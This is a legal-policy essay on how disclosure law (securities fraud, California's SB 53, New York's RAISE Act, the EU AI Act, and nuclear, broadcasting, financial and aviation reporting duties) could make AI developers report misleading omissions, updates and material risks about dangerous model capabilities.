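An AI developer could use the ruling to argue that its silence about the power grid is not a statement. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the developer to sign a statement such as "We know of no other dangerous capability," which would be false if the developer had knowingly left one out.

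Section 11 of the Securities Act deals with silence more directly. It creates liability for omitting a material fact "required to be stated therein" from the registration statement that a company files before selling securities to the public. An investor doesn't have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Act's criminal clause, the U.S. Code's *§ 77x. Penalties*, covers all three kinds of violation when they are willful: untrue statements of material fact, omissions of required facts, and omissions that make other statements misleading. Without the willfulness requirement, this clause would be a good model for an AI law, though the usefulness of its ban on omitting required facts would depend on which facts the law required.

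In *Doing Things With Half-Truths*, Ahson Azmat objects to how securities law now sorts these cases. Courts ask whether an omission is "pure", or compare what a company literally said with what it implied. Azmat considers this too mechanical to fit how language works, and thinks it lets companies escape liability through careful wording. He sees the largest gaps in narrative explanations, where strategic omissions can do the most damage. He would instead treat a filing as an action rather than a string of words, and ask whether the company intentionally concealed a material fact when it filed. Under that test, Macquarie's silence could count as deception if it was deliberate. Azmat also expects his approach to discourage frivolous lawsuits.

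His criticism applies strongly to AI safety reports, which contain a lot of narrative. But a test of intent seems a poor remedy for them. The regulator would have to prove what the company meant, and the company holds most of the evidence. People who mislead with true statements often think they are being honest, as the bargaining experiments showed. A developer whose staff sincerely thought the March sentence was fair would pass Azmat's test, even though the official would be just as badly informed.

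A more mechanical test is whether the developer made a statement but left out a fact that would have changed what a reasonable reader concluded. Anyone with the report and the test logs can apply it. The company's lawyers can also apply it before filing to learn which fact to add. Burger's worry about juries guessing at an "intent to mislead" also supports this test. The test doesn't cover a developer that says nothing, but a list of required facts can deal with much of that problem.

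### What the AI statutes forbid

None of the main AI laws prohibits only "false" statements. They differ in how they treat omissions, which statements they cover, and what the company must have known.

| Law | Key words | What the words apply to | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "materially false or misleading statement" | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also about following their safety frameworks | No violation if the statement was in good faith and reasonable |
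| New York's RAISE Act, original version | "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" | Documents produced under the Act's transparency section, and statements about them | The developer must have acted knowingly |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | "materially false or misleading statement" | The same as California | The same as California |
| EU AI Act | "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" | Information supplied to the European Commission, most clearly in reply to a request | Intent or negligence |

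California's text, as Public.Law reproduces it, covers the March sentence. The surgeon in *Thompson* made a misleading statement by leaving out the deaths, and our developer did the same by leaving out April. Federal rulings do not bind California's courts on the meaning of a California statute, but those courts would probably agree that such omissions make a statement misleading.

A developer's lawyer could still attack the wording by the method Roberts used. The California Legislature's *CA Corp Code Section 25302* covers securities advertisements that are "false or misleading" and, separately, those that omit a statement needed to keep the rest from misleading. The lawyer would argue that SB 53 does not cover half-truths, because the legislature named omissions in Section 25302 but not in SB 53. The argument should fail, because true statements usually mislead through what they leave out,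 and "misleading" would cover very little else if it excluded omissions. The legislature could have avoided the dispute by copying its earlier wording.

New York began with broader language in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which expressly covered omissions. Within months, the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that version and adopted California's formula almost word for word. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

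Dropping omissions from the prohibition weakened the law, but the amendment also strengthened it. Under the original wording, the state would have had to prove that a developer misled people knowingly. In a large company, the testers may know something that the people who write the report do not, and it isn't obvious whose knowledge would count. The new wording doesn't require such proof, although it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

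The amendment also extends the ban from statements in or about documents produced under the Act's transparency section to any statement about catastrophic risk, whoever hears it. Pao and colleagues read the new ban as covering confidential filings to the state, and its plain wording would also cover an executive's remarks in an interview.

The original banned statements that were "false or materially misleading", so a knowing falsehood was a violation, however trivial. The new version moves "materially" before both adjectives, where it probably limits both.

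Both states penalize missing content in a separate clause. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty for a large developer that fails to publish or transmit "a compliant document", and New York's penalty clause uses the same phrase. Our developer violates that requirement by leaving out the outside laboratory, even if the omission doesn't make any sentence in the report misleading. In effect, the two states have adopted Section 11's rule on required facts, though they require far fewer facts.

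These penalties apply only to large developers. Both laws forbid smaller frontier developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but neither sets a penalty for doing so. The law firm Davis Polk overstates this gap in New York when it writes that the Act provides no enforcement of the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause covers any statement by a large developer that violates either part of the ban.

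The EU's AI Act adds the word "incomplete". Article 101 lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". To prove that information is incomplete, the Commission has to show only that something is missing, not that anyone would draw a false conclusion.

But an answer can be incomplete only in relation to a question. No safety report contains everything a developer knows about a model, so a general ban on incomplete reports would make every report unlawful. Cautious companies would send the regulator thousands of pages, in which the April results would be hard to find. The AI Act largely avoids this problem because the phrase appears in its clause on the Commission's requests for information, and the request determines what a complete answer is. It is less clear whether the phrase also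 covers reports that developers volunteer. If it does not, the Commission would have to rely on the Act's other duties to document and assess models.

### How the European Commission has used nearly the same words

The Commission's powers to fine AI developers are new, but it has enforced similar wording against companies seeking merger approval. The EU Merger Regulation allows fines for "incorrect or misleading" information in a merger notification or in a reply to an ordinary request. It adds "incomplete" only for replies to a request that the Commission makes by formal decision. If a notification is incomplete, the deadline for the Commission's review instead doesn't start to run until the company supplies what is missing. An AI law could similarly treat a report with blank answers as not yet filed.

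In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million over its purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp. In 2014 Facebook had told the Commission, in the notification and again in reply to a request for information, that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook employees had known it. Facebook said the errors were not intentional.

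The Commission treated the notification and the reply as two separate infringements. It left its approval of the merger in place because it had already considered what would happen if matching were possible. It therefore imposed the fine without having to show that the false information had changed the outcome. This matters for AI because an official who receives a misleading report may have no decision to make at that moment, and could not easily show what he would have done with the truth.

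The case against General Electric was simpler. In January 2017 the company asked the Commission for approval to buy LM Wind, which makes wind turbine blades. It stated that it had no offshore turbine in development more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. The Commission learned from another company that General Electric was then offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. General Electric withdrew its notification and submitted a new one with the missing information, and the Commission approved the purchase that March. In April 2019 the Commission fined General Electric €52 million, although the company had corrected the information before the purchase was approved.

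AI developers could easily make similar statements. Facebook's claim resembles an assurance that a model can't do something its developer's own engineers have seen it do, and General Electric's resembles a denial that a stronger model is coming.

The two cases are weak precedents for half-truths, though. The problem in both was that the companies had told the Commission something incorrect, so neither shows how the Commission would treat a reply in which every sentence is true. Neither case depended on the word "incomplete", either.

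### The same report under each wording

The table applies each wording to the developer's report. It assumes that every omitted or misstated fact is important enough to count, that no good-faith exception applies, and that the report falls within each law's scope. For the EU, it also assumes that the report answers a request to describe all tests for chemical weapons, who carried them out, and the results.

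| Wording | Testers falsely called chemists | April successes left out | Outside laboratory left out | Power-grid discovery left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "False" | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | Covered | Covered | Not covered, unless a statement implies there was none | Not covered |
| Section 11 | Covered | Covered | Covered as a required fact | Not covered |
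| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Covered | Covered | Covered by the separate clause on compliant documents | Not covered |
| Original RAISE Act | Covered if the developer knew | Covered if the developer knew | Probably covered if the developer knew | Arguable |
| EU AI Act | Covered if at least negligent | Covered if at least negligent | Covered if at least negligent | Not covered, because the request was about chemistry |

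The original RAISE Act is the most likely to cover the power-grid discovery, because it mentioned omissions without tying them to a statement. The developer could still argue that "materially misleading" applies to omissions as well as statements, and that a report about chemistry gives no impression about power grids.

Under the EU's wording, the result depends on what the official asks. If the official asked for every dangerous capability the developer knows of, an answer that left out the power grid would be incomplete. Without such a request, a law could reliably cover the engineer's discovery only by requiring the developer to disclose it, whatever else the developer had chosen to write about.

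## Deciding what a developer must volunteer

The ordinary law of fraud would not require the developer to report its engineer's discovery about the power grid. Under the common law, the rules English and American judges have developed case by case, people can usually keep information to themselves, even when they know the other side would want it.

A Massachusetts court took this rule a long way in *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank*, a 1942 decision. The buyer of a house complained that the bank selling it had known about termites and kept quiet. The court held that the bank would not be liable even if that was true, because the law did not punish "bare nondisclosure". The judges could not see how to make a rule for termites that would not extend to every other hidden defect. (Legislatures have since managed it. In California, most people selling a home must fill in a form about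 the defects they know of.)

### When the common law requires people to speak

The best-known list of exceptions is section 551 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law that many courts follow. Under it, someone who fails to disclose a fact he has a duty to disclose is liable as though he had said the fact did not exist.

The duty can come from a relationship of trust, such as a lawyer's with a client, or from something the person has already said. He must add whatever he knows would keep a partial or ambiguous statement from misleading, and he must disclose any fact he later learns that makes an earlier statement untrue or misleading. Even if he has said nothing, Section 551 requires him to reveal a fact basic to the deal if he knows that the other side is mistaken about it and would reasonably expect him to mention it, for instance because of the customs of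 the trade.

That last exception doesn't cover the power grid, because section 551 applies only between the parties to a business transaction, and an AI regulator isn't in one with a developer. Oregon's Supreme Court applied this limit in *United States Nat. Bank of Oregon v. Fought* (Lent, 1981). A bank had lent a company more than $1.4 million and had the right to approve its payments. The company's president began diverting money to his own account. The company's accountants knew this but kept bringing the bank lists of checks to approve without mentioning it, and the bank lost over $100,000. The court held that section 551 did not apply because the accountants were not parties to a transaction with the bank, though the bank could still win if it proved that they had knowingly or recklessly misled it.

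The duties also end when the deal closes. In June 2012 a Texas roofing company paid about $339,000 for 12,000 bundles of shingles, which the seller agreed to store. That December the seller returned some of the shingles to its own supplier to pay down debt. A salesman found out and did not tell the roofing company, which never received 8,468 of the bundles. In *CLC Roofing, Inc. v. E.G. Helzer* (Pittman, 2019), a Texas appeals court held that the salesman had no duty to speak up, because section 551 does not cover what a party learns after the sale. A developer may make its most important discoveries months after it files a report, and the regulator still needs to know about them.

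### What other industries must tell their regulators

A legislature that wants developers to volunteer facts therefore has to create the duty itself. Four existing rules could serve as models, although the broadcasting rule does not make silence alone a breach.

| Industry | Who must speak | About what | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | Companies that hold or want a license | Information they have "identified" as having "a significant implication" for public safety or national defense | Two working days | Civil fines; loss of the license for a material false statement |
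| Broadcasting and telecoms (US) | Companies that hold or want a license, and anyone under investigation | Facts that keep their other statements from being "incorrect or misleading" | When they make the statement | Regulatory sanctions; up to five years in prison for intentional deception |
| Finance (UK) | Firms and their senior managers | Anything "of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice" | "Appropriate", but immediately for serious matters | Fines and bans |
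| Airliners (US, since 2020) | Manufacturers that hold or want approval for a design | "Safety critical information" of listed kinds | As the regulator directs | Up to $1 million for each knowing violation |

The nuclear rule has an unusual history, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first punished silence under a law that banned only false statements. Virginia Electric and Power Company had not told the NRC about a geological fault at North Anna, where it wanted to build reactors. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), a licensing board found that the company had made 12 false statements between 1968 and 1973. The board fined it $60,000, part of the heaviest penalties in the board's 13-year history. After appeals within the NRC, seven of the 12 findings and $32,500 of the fine remained.

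In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the Fourth Circuit held that a statute penalizing "any material false statement" also covered silence on "issues of major importance to licensing decisions". The court accepted the NRC's argument that it needed full information to do its job. All sides agreed that the company had believed its statements, and the NRC's appeal board had separately ruled that the reactors could operate safely at the site. The company still had to pay a penalty, because the NRC, not the company, was supposed to decide whether the geologic fault at the site mattered.

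It would be risky to rely on that reading today. In *Thompson*, the Supreme Court insisted that "false" means false. That case concerned a different statute, but a court that followed it would probably not read the word as creating a duty to volunteer facts. The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) uses clearer language. It requires anything a licensee submits to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", and its second paragraph creates the duty, shown in the table, to volunteer information.

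That second duty has a serious gap, because a company breaks it only by withholding information that it "has identified" as significant. If our engineer mentioned the power grid in a chat message and no manager ever assessed the message, the developer would have nothing to report. Under the FCA's *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements*, a British financial firm must report serious matters immediately once it "has information which reasonably suggests" that they have occurred or may occur. An AI law should use the British trigger, because under the American one a developer can avoid the duty by never deciding whether a finding is significant.

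The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, has a rule against misleading omissions, but like the securities rule in *Macquarie*, it does not apply to a station that has said nothing on a subject. The notice in the Federal Register (2003) describes how the FCC extended an earlier rule to more people, including anyone who has received a letter of inquiry. They may not intentionally omit a material fact needed to keep a statement from misleading, and they need a reasonable basis for anything they put in writing. The rule also covers oral answers in an investigation, a feature worth copying. An FCC list of criminal penalties connects breaches to the general federal statute on false statements, which sets the five-year maximum.

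The British rule is the broadest. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of financial firms, and its Principle 11 requires them to disclose "anything relating to the firm of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice". This is a duty of candour, a standing obligation that includes correcting earlier statements. Principle 11 also covers a firm's unregulated activities and takes account of other companies in its group. Taking account of the group could matter in AI when one company trains a model and another in the same group sells it.

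Senior managers owe the same duty personally. LexBlog's *New Notice in a Nutshell briefing* (2026) describes the FCA's decision to fine Carlos Fuenmayor of BancTrust Investment Bank £99,600 for not telling it that an American regulator had investigated him in 2017 and sanctioned him in 2019, or that Venezuelan authorities had frozen his accounts. According to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*, the FCA learned of the freeze in 2023 from a Spanish-language press article. When it asked the bank about the article, Fuenmayor contributed to a reply that did not mention the freeze. The FCA found him negligent. He is challenging the decision before the Upper Tribunal, so it is not yet a firm precedent.

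The penalties can end a career. The FCA banned Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, from senior roles in finance after the bank sent it a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Farrer & Co's *Enforcement and litigation update* lists among his breaches a failure to disclose what the FCA would reasonably expect to be told, and reports that the Upper Tribunal upheld the ban but cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million. A similar personal duty would be useful in AI, where a head of research may know of a danger that the people writing the company's report do not.

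It is harder to tell what a breach of candour alone costs a firm, because regulators usually punish it along with other failings. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks' finances, has a rule with almost the same wording. The £2 million penalty in the PRA's *Final Notice* to The Bank of London Group and its parent also covers breaches of the rules on integrity, prudence and adequate financial resources.

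### The Boeing 737 MAX and the law that followed

American aviation acquired its duty after two crashes. Boeing had equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots. The company told the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides on pilot training that MCAS would operate only in an unusual high-speed maneuver. Boeing later extended it to much lower speeds. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that one of its technical pilots noticed the change in a simulator in November 2016, and that he and a colleague concealed it from the training group. The group removed MCAS from its report on training, and pilots' manuals did not explain it. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS forced down two planes, and 346 people died. (A jury acquitted the first technical pilot of fraud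 in 2022.)

The Justice Department also acknowledged that other Boeing employees had told FAA officials judging the plane's airworthiness that MCAS now worked at lower speeds. So the agency had the information, but the officials responsible for training did not. The FCA's guidance addresses this problem by making firms responsible for ensuring that matters are "properly and clearly communicated". An AI law could require the developer to send any new fact that affects a report to every official who received that report.

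In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers of airliners to give the FAA "safety critical information". This includes how a system works and how it can fail, if it can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. That describes MCAS well, but Congress could write it only because it knew what had gone wrong. A legislature trying to list the dangers of AI in advance has much less evidence to work from.

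### A fixed list for models that developers use internally

Despite that difficulty, a list can be very useful where the law now leaves the contents of a report open, as it does in California and New York for the confidential summaries on internal models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose 15 questions in four categories and say developers should answer four of them first, one from each category. The questions cover any model that helps with important internal work such as AI research, producing training data or running safety tests, even if the public can use the same model.

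| Category | Question to answer first | Examples of the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models? | Scores on tests of AI research; share of internal computing that these models use |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction |
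| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? | How the developer tried to defeat them; results of tests for unintended goals |
| Governance | Which worrying behaviors does the developer monitor, and how would it respond? | Prohibited uses; who has access |

These questions would be much better than an open-ended summary. If a developer reported that experts reviewed 80 percent of changes to its training process in one quarter and 20 percent in the next, an official would immediately know what to ask about. Omitting the number would leave a visible gap. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers already publish some of this material, so the extra work should be modest after the first report.

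But a developer could answer all 15 questions truthfully without revealing the engineer's discovery. The capabilities question covers how internal models differ from public ones, so if the public model can also break into a power grid's computers, the developer has no difference to report. The governance question covers which behaviors the developer monitors and how it plans to respond, but not whether it has seen any of those behaviors. In their discussion, Charnock and colleagues recommend disclosing recent incidents, but no question in their table requires it. Adding two questions would fix both problems, but someone would eventually find a third gap.

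Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that developers might treat it as the most they need to disclose. People who have filled in every box can easily feel that they have told the regulator everything. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that officials and companies followed formal procedures while engaging in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

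A duty of candour would cover the engineer's discovery even if no one had predicted it. An office set up to watch for catastrophic risks would obviously expect to hear that a model can attack a power grid. None of the AI laws in California, New York or the EU expressly imposes such a duty.

### Whether a duty of candour is too vague to obey

Companies object that they can't comply with a duty whose content depends on what an official expects. The FCA's documents give them some support. *PRIN Sch 2 Notification requirements*, a table meant to give firms a quick overview, lists both the required content and the time allowed for a disclosure under Principle 11 as "Appropriate". Allen & Overy's *FCA Principle 11* describes some surprise over the FCA's position that firms must report their own breaches of competition law, and always had to. If specialist lawyers could miss this requirement in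 a rule they had worked with for years, an AI company could certainly miss one in a new rule.

In the United States the objection is also constitutional. A company must have fair notice of what the law forbids before the government can punish it. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's sanctions against two television networks for airing brief indecent material because the agency had not given them that notice.

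The FCA publishes examples of what firms should report, such as restructurings that could significantly change a firm's risks and significant failures of its systems or controls. In June 2026 it added figures to the guidance on compensation, so firms now know that a likely bill of £10 million is large enough to report. The list of examples opens with "includes, but is not limited to". A drafter should keep those words, because American courts sometimes read a general phrase as covering only things similar to the examples beside it.

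The existence of borderline cases also doesn't make the central ones unclear. A developer could reasonably doubt that the regulator wants to hear about a two-point rise in a chemistry score, but not that it wants to hear about the power grid. When a case is doubtful, the developer can ask, and the FCA encourages firms to raise matters early, before they commit themselves.

The more troubling difference is that British firms can consult decades of guidance and enforcement decisions to work out what their regulator expects. California's Office of Emergency Services began receiving AI developers' confidential summaries only in 2026, so nobody outside it can know much yet about what it expects. Some developers would respond by sending everything, as they would under a general ban on incomplete reports.

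A new regulator should therefore have both a list of required disclosures and a duty of candour, with different penalties. A developer that left out a listed item would be fined, without any argument about what it was expected to disclose. The duty of candour would apply only to catastrophic risks, and the regulator would publish examples of what developers must disclose under it, adding more as it learned. In its first years, the regulator could fine developers under this duty only for withholding facts that resembled a published example or that no competent developer could have thought irrelevant. For other omissions, it would issue a written warning and add the case to the examples. Some early omissions would go unpunished, but later developers would have the notice that a court would look for.

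### Correcting and updating earlier reports

A report can also turn out to be misleading after the developer files it, in two ways that call for different rules. Suppose our developer reports on April 1 that its testers tried 400 times in March and never succeeded. If an engineer finds in May that a logging error hid three successes, the report was wrong from the start and the developer has an error to correct. If there was no logging error and the April tests produced 31 successes, the statement about March is still true, but the report's conclusion that the risk is low is out of date, so the developer has something to update.

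The case for a duty to correct is strong and old. Lent quotes the British judge Lord Blackburn, who said in 1880 that someone who discovers that his honest statement was untrue "can no longer honestly keep up that silence". Correction also takes little effort, because the company already has the new fact and knows which sentence it affects. Two working days, the period in the nuclear rule, would be enough for a short notice, and a full explanation could follow later.

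Courts have disagreed about whether someone must update a statement that was true when made. In a Maine case from 1906, a shoe retailer gave a wholesaler a statement of his finances to get credit, and agreed that it would count as a new statement with every purchase until he told the wholesaler otherwise. The statement later became untrue, he went on buying without saying so, and the court held him liable for fraud. In a Minnesota case from 1898, a merchant described his finances accurately, they worsened, and he bought goods from a wholesaler 15 to 18 months later. That court found no false representation. Lent considers the two decisions contradictory, but the Maine retailer's agreement is an important difference between them.

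A legislature could use the same device by treating every safety report as repeated on the first day of each quarter until the developer amends or withdraws it. A conclusion that was sound in April but indefensible by July would then count as a new misleading statement in July, which the existing prohibitions would cover. The developer would have to reread its old reports four times a year, which is a manageable burden.

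Some changes are serious enough that a developer should report them before the next quarterly report. Charnock and colleagues propose a new report on internal models every 90 days or after a "significant change", whichever comes first, but acknowledge that the phrase still has to be defined. They discuss a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that developers report any change that invalidates their safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. That is a better trigger than a change in the model itself, since developers alter their models constantly and most alterations don't affect the argument. The EU's code of practice similarly requires an update when the developer has reason to believe that its justification for accepting a risk no longer holds.

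California's law is weaker on this point. A large developer must publish material changes to its safety framework within 30 days, but it has no deadline for correcting or updating a system card unless it releases a new or substantially modified model. If the April tests were on the model released in March, the developer would have no deadline for amending the card.

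## Setting the threshold of importance

Our developer's system card leaves out the April successes. Suppose it also gives the wrong date for one of the March test sessions. Punishing both equally would be unreasonable, so disclosure laws usually set a threshold of materiality, which is how important a fact must be before misstating or omitting it breaks the law. SB 53 bans only "materially" false or misleading statements and doesn't define the word. A court would probably look to federal cases on materiality, most of which are about investors.

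### What matters to an investor

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court set the test that most American lawyers start from. National Industries owned 34 percent of TSC and wanted to buy all its assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal, but left out that National's president chaired TSC's board. The statement said an investment bank had found a "substantial premium" in the offer, but not that the bank valued some of the securities National was offering at about $3.50 each, when the market price was $5.25. The appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common shares from 22 percent to 2 percent.

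The appeals court held that both omissions were material, because it counted any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this threshold was too low, because executives afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It held instead that a fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would think it important to their vote, because it significantly alters the "total mix" of information they have. This test does not require proof that the fact would have changed the vote.

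Under this test, the Court could not call the omissions material without a trial. Shareholders already knew that five of TSC's ten directors came from National, so they had less to learn from the chairman's identity. And the companies calculated that the premium was still 14 percent at the share prices of early October, when they set the terms.

The same fact can therefore be material in one report and trivial in another. An official who knows only of the 400 failures in March would be very surprised by 31 successes in 100 attempts in April. If the card had already reported 29 successes in February, the April figure would add little. A developer might stretch this reasoning by claiming that an engineer's conference talk had already added the April results to the total mix of information. To prevent this, an AI law should count only what the developer has told the regulator or published in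 its required reports.

The test is harder to apply to something that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied three times, in 1977 and 1978, that it was negotiating a merger or knew why its shares were trading heavily. It then agreed to a takeover, and investors who had already sold their shares sued. The company argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule and weighed the probability of the event against its magnitude. A takeover ends a small company's independence, so even early talks can be material, though most of them probably fail.

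The Court also held that a company's wish for secrecy has no bearing on whether a fact is important. An AI developer therefore could not call a finding immaterial because publishing it would help attackers, although that risk is relevant to who should see the finding. And the Court held that denying a trivial fact does not make it material, so the wrong date in our developer's card would break no rule unless the date affected the conclusion.

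Early evidence of harm is often thin, a problem the U.S. Supreme Court addressed in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold a cold remedy, Zicam, which investors said brought in about 70 percent of its sales. They alleged that researchers had warned the company since 1999 about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and that one doctor had seen ten such patients by September 2003. Matrixx told the market that Zicam was "poised for growth". It also warned that lawsuits could hurt the business, but didn't mention that two customers had already sued.

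Matrixx argued that investors didn't need to hear about such reports until there were enough to be statistically significant, meaning more than chance would easily explain. The justices unanimously rejected this argument, according to Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test*. They reasoned, as quoted in The National Law Review, that doctors and regulators act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so reasonable investors sometimes would too.

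The ruling did not make every complaint material. The Food and Drug Administration logged nearly 500,000 reports of adverse events in 2009. Reichertz's *A MATRIXX Revolution, Part II* quotes the Court's requirement of "something more", which can come from the source, content and context of the reports. The Court also did not decide that Zicam was harmful. Matrixx had pointed to two clinical trials in which nobody lost their sense of smell because of the active ingredient, and Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* stresses that the ruling was about what investors would want to know.

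An AI developer could make Matrixx's argument. Suppose its testers try 400 times to get nerve-agent instructions from an old model and never succeed, then succeed three times in 400 tries with a new one. If the two models were equally dangerous, all three successes would still fall on the same model about a quarter of the time, so the difference is far from statistically significant. But if a chemist has checked the three answers and found that they would work, an official needs to know that, even though the test doesn't show that the new model is more dangerous than the old one.

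### What matters to a government

The case most like a report to a regulator is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), usually known as *Escobar*. Yarushka Rivera, a 17-year-old patient of a Massachusetts mental health clinic, died after a seizure. Her mother and stepfather learned that only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program, using codes that implied its staff were qualified.

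The Court held that such bills could be fraudulent half-truths, but only if the omission was material, which depends on "the likely or actual behavior of the recipient". The government's right to refuse payment doesn't by itself make an omission material. The government's lawyers had argued that a contractor who broke a rule to buy American staplers would be liable for not disclosing it, even if officials routinely paid contractors who used foreign ones. The Court called this view "extraordinarily expansive". If officials pay a bill in full despite knowing of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation is immaterial.

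A disclosure duty for AI could be almost useless if a fact were material only when it would change the outcome. SB 53 doesn't require anyone's approval to release a model, so a developer could say that nearly any omission changed no decision. SCOTUSblog reads *Escobar* as setting this test, which is stricter than *TSC*. That reading probably goes too far, since the opinion also quotes a definition that covers anything with a "natural tendency to influence" the payment, but a developer's lawyers would certainly argue for it.

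Using a regulator's past behavior as evidence of what is important also creates a problem. If an understaffed office failed to follow up on two warnings, the developer could cite that failure as proof that a third was unimportant. An AI law should state that a regulator's inaction on similar facts does not by itself make them immaterial. Officials who don't want a certain kind of information can say so in published guidance.

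### Adapting the test to a regulator

A workable definition for AI would adapt *TSC*'s test to officials instead of shareholders. A fact would be material if there is a substantial likelihood that a competent official responsible for preventing catastrophes would consider it important in deciding whether to act. Acting would include asking a question, requiring a test, inspecting the developer or warning another agency.

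Under this definition, harm to third parties counts in its own right. Injuries to Zicam's users mattered to Matrixx's investors because Zicam brought in most of the company's revenue. If it had brought in 1 percent, the same injuries might have been immaterial to investors, even though the users would have been harmed just as much.

This is a reason to be careful with proposals to rely on securities law. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want public companies to report AI incidents, such as major service outages, based on their effects on operations, customers or financial results, instead of "abstract AI capability". That would give investors better information than they have now. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related filings of the type that companies make after significant events, and almost all concerned commercial ventures.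 But if a model could explain how to make a nerve agent and nobody had yet misused it, the company might have no effect on its business to report.

A fact can also be material to a regulator because it would prompt an inspection, even if it shows no danger. The easier the fact is to check, the less suspicious it has to be before an official would want to hear about it. Suppose the developer has lost the logs of 30 of its 400 attempts in March. The most likely explanation is a failed disk, and an investor would hardly care. An official would want to know, because the missing attempts could include successes and he could ask for the backup the same afternoon.

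### Weighing probability against magnitude

Suppose the developer has two unreported findings. One is a 20 percent chance that, over the next year, a six-hour outage will cost customers $2 million. The other is a 0.1 percent chance that someone will use the model in an attack that kills 1,000 people. The outage is 200 times as likely, and the developer's engineers probably spend far more time discussing it.

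Multiplying probability by magnitude gives an expected loss of $400,000 from the outage and one expected death from the attack. An official could rank the outage higher only if he valued a life at less than $400,000.

But nobody can measure a 0.1 percent chance of something that has never happened. Suppose the developer's experts think their estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and that an inspection costing $1 million would halve the risk of an attack.

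| Chance of the attack | Expected deaths | Value of a life at which the outage matters equally | Cost of the inspection per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | $4 million | $20 million |
| 0.1% | 1 | $400,000 | $2 million |
| 1% | 10 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.37% (average of the three) | 3.7 | about $108,000 | about $540,000 |

At the lowest estimate, the inspection might not be worth its cost, and an official who valued a life at $3 million would worry more about the outage. At the highest, the inspection is well worth its cost. If all three estimates are equally likely, the expected number of deaths is 3.7, compared with one under the middle estimate. The average is higher because the high estimate is nine deaths above the middle one, while the low estimate is only 0.9 below it. So when a disaster is very unlikely, uncertainty about its probability usually makes the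 risk more important to report.

A developer that wanted to stay silent would choose the 0.01 percent estimate. Developers should therefore have to disclose the whole range of estimates and the evidence for it, and materiality should be judged by the average estimate or a higher one.

The top of the range should rest on evidence, such as the April results, because anyone can make a remote possibility look material by imagining enough deaths. Even then, the arithmetic is only an aid to judgment. In *Basic*, the Court quoted an advisory committee's warning that nobody can translate materiality into a numerical formula. A 0.1 percent chance of 1,000 deaths and one certain death have the same number of expected deaths, but many people would think the first is worse.

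### How SB 53's figures work with "materially"

California's legislators set a numerical threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The ban on misleading statements also includes the qualifier "materially".

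The Act uses some form of "material" to describe how likely the harm must be, how much the model must contribute to it and how important the misstatement must be. It gives no guidance on any of the three, so a court may have to decide them.

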